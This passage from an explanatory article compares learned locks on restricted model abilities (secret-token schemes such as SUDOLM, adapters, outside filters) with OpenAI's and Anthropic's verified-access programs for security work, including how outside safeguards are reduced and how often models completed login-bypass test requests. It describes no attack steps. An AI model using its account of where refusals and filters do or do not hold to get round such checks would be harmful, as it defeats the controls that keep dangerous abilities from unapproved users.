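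Liu and colleagues' objection to the cost of separate models is weaker for adapters, which can take only minutes to train. But adapters still make the service more complicated to run, as Chen and colleagues point out. With Chen and colleagues' special tokens, the provider doesn't have to change its infrastructure, because requests with and without the tokens can share a batch on the same model.

Liu and colleagues also object that an outside filter would block answers that mix public and restricted information, and this objection is harder to dismiss. But unlike a learned lock, a filter can inspect the finished answer, so it can catch restricted material whichever jailbreak produced it. The owner can also update the filter without changing the model.

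### How AI companies give verified users more access

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic ran programs that gave approved security professionals more help with work such as testing software for weaknesses. Both companies check permission in their account systems, and neither describes a secret phrase that users type. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities.

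OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue removed the outside safeguards that screened requests to the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further to improve its security skills and reduce refusals.

OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as ones for getting past a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the outside safeguards and 2.0 percent without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. Removing the filter made almost no difference because the model still refused the requests. The test didn't measure the more routine defensive work that Blue is meant for. For the riskiest requests, OpenAI trained a separate model for a different group of users, a solution that Liu and colleagues had considered too expensive.

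According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company using the API must pass verification, and then one of its owners must turn on access for a particular project. Each request must use that project's key and select the access level in the access_programs.cyber field. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, omits the field, the standard safeguards apply even if the company has been approved.

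This field resembles a marker that doesn't have to be secret. OpenAI publishes its possible values on a help page, but they work only with a key from an approved project. On some newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, the right value reduces refusals without changing the model name. OpenAI's guides don't explain how. The value could relax a filter, send the request to different weights, or add something to the model's input. In the last case, the added input would be a server-inserted marker.

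Changes to a project's access take up to about 15 minutes, which is much faster than retraining a model. Individual users also need a physical security key, and OpenAI can withdraw approval from those who no longer have one on their account. Account systems also have faults. OpenAI corrected one in its verification process, then removed access from some individual Blue users and asked them to apply again.

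Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, which administrators assign to workspaces or roles. The two higher levels are open only to organizations, with limits of 75 and 25 approved users. If an organization using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under. In October, Anthropic described the program as offering "reduced blocking classifiers", so at least part of the change happens in filters outside the model. The model itself may still refuse requests from approved users.

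Under Anthropic's rules, ordinary credentials are also much less permanent than the fixed key in SUDOLM. At the lowest level, the keys that software uses to connect must expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys at that level. A hospital replacing a learned marker that often would have to retrain its model every week. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access if it finds any.

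Account checks control who gets the more permissive service, but they don't remove dangerous abilities from the models that everyone else uses. In one test of turning a browser flaw into a full attack, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access outperformed the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The general model therefore already had much of the ability, and keeping unapproved users from using it still depended on the model's refusals and the filters around it.
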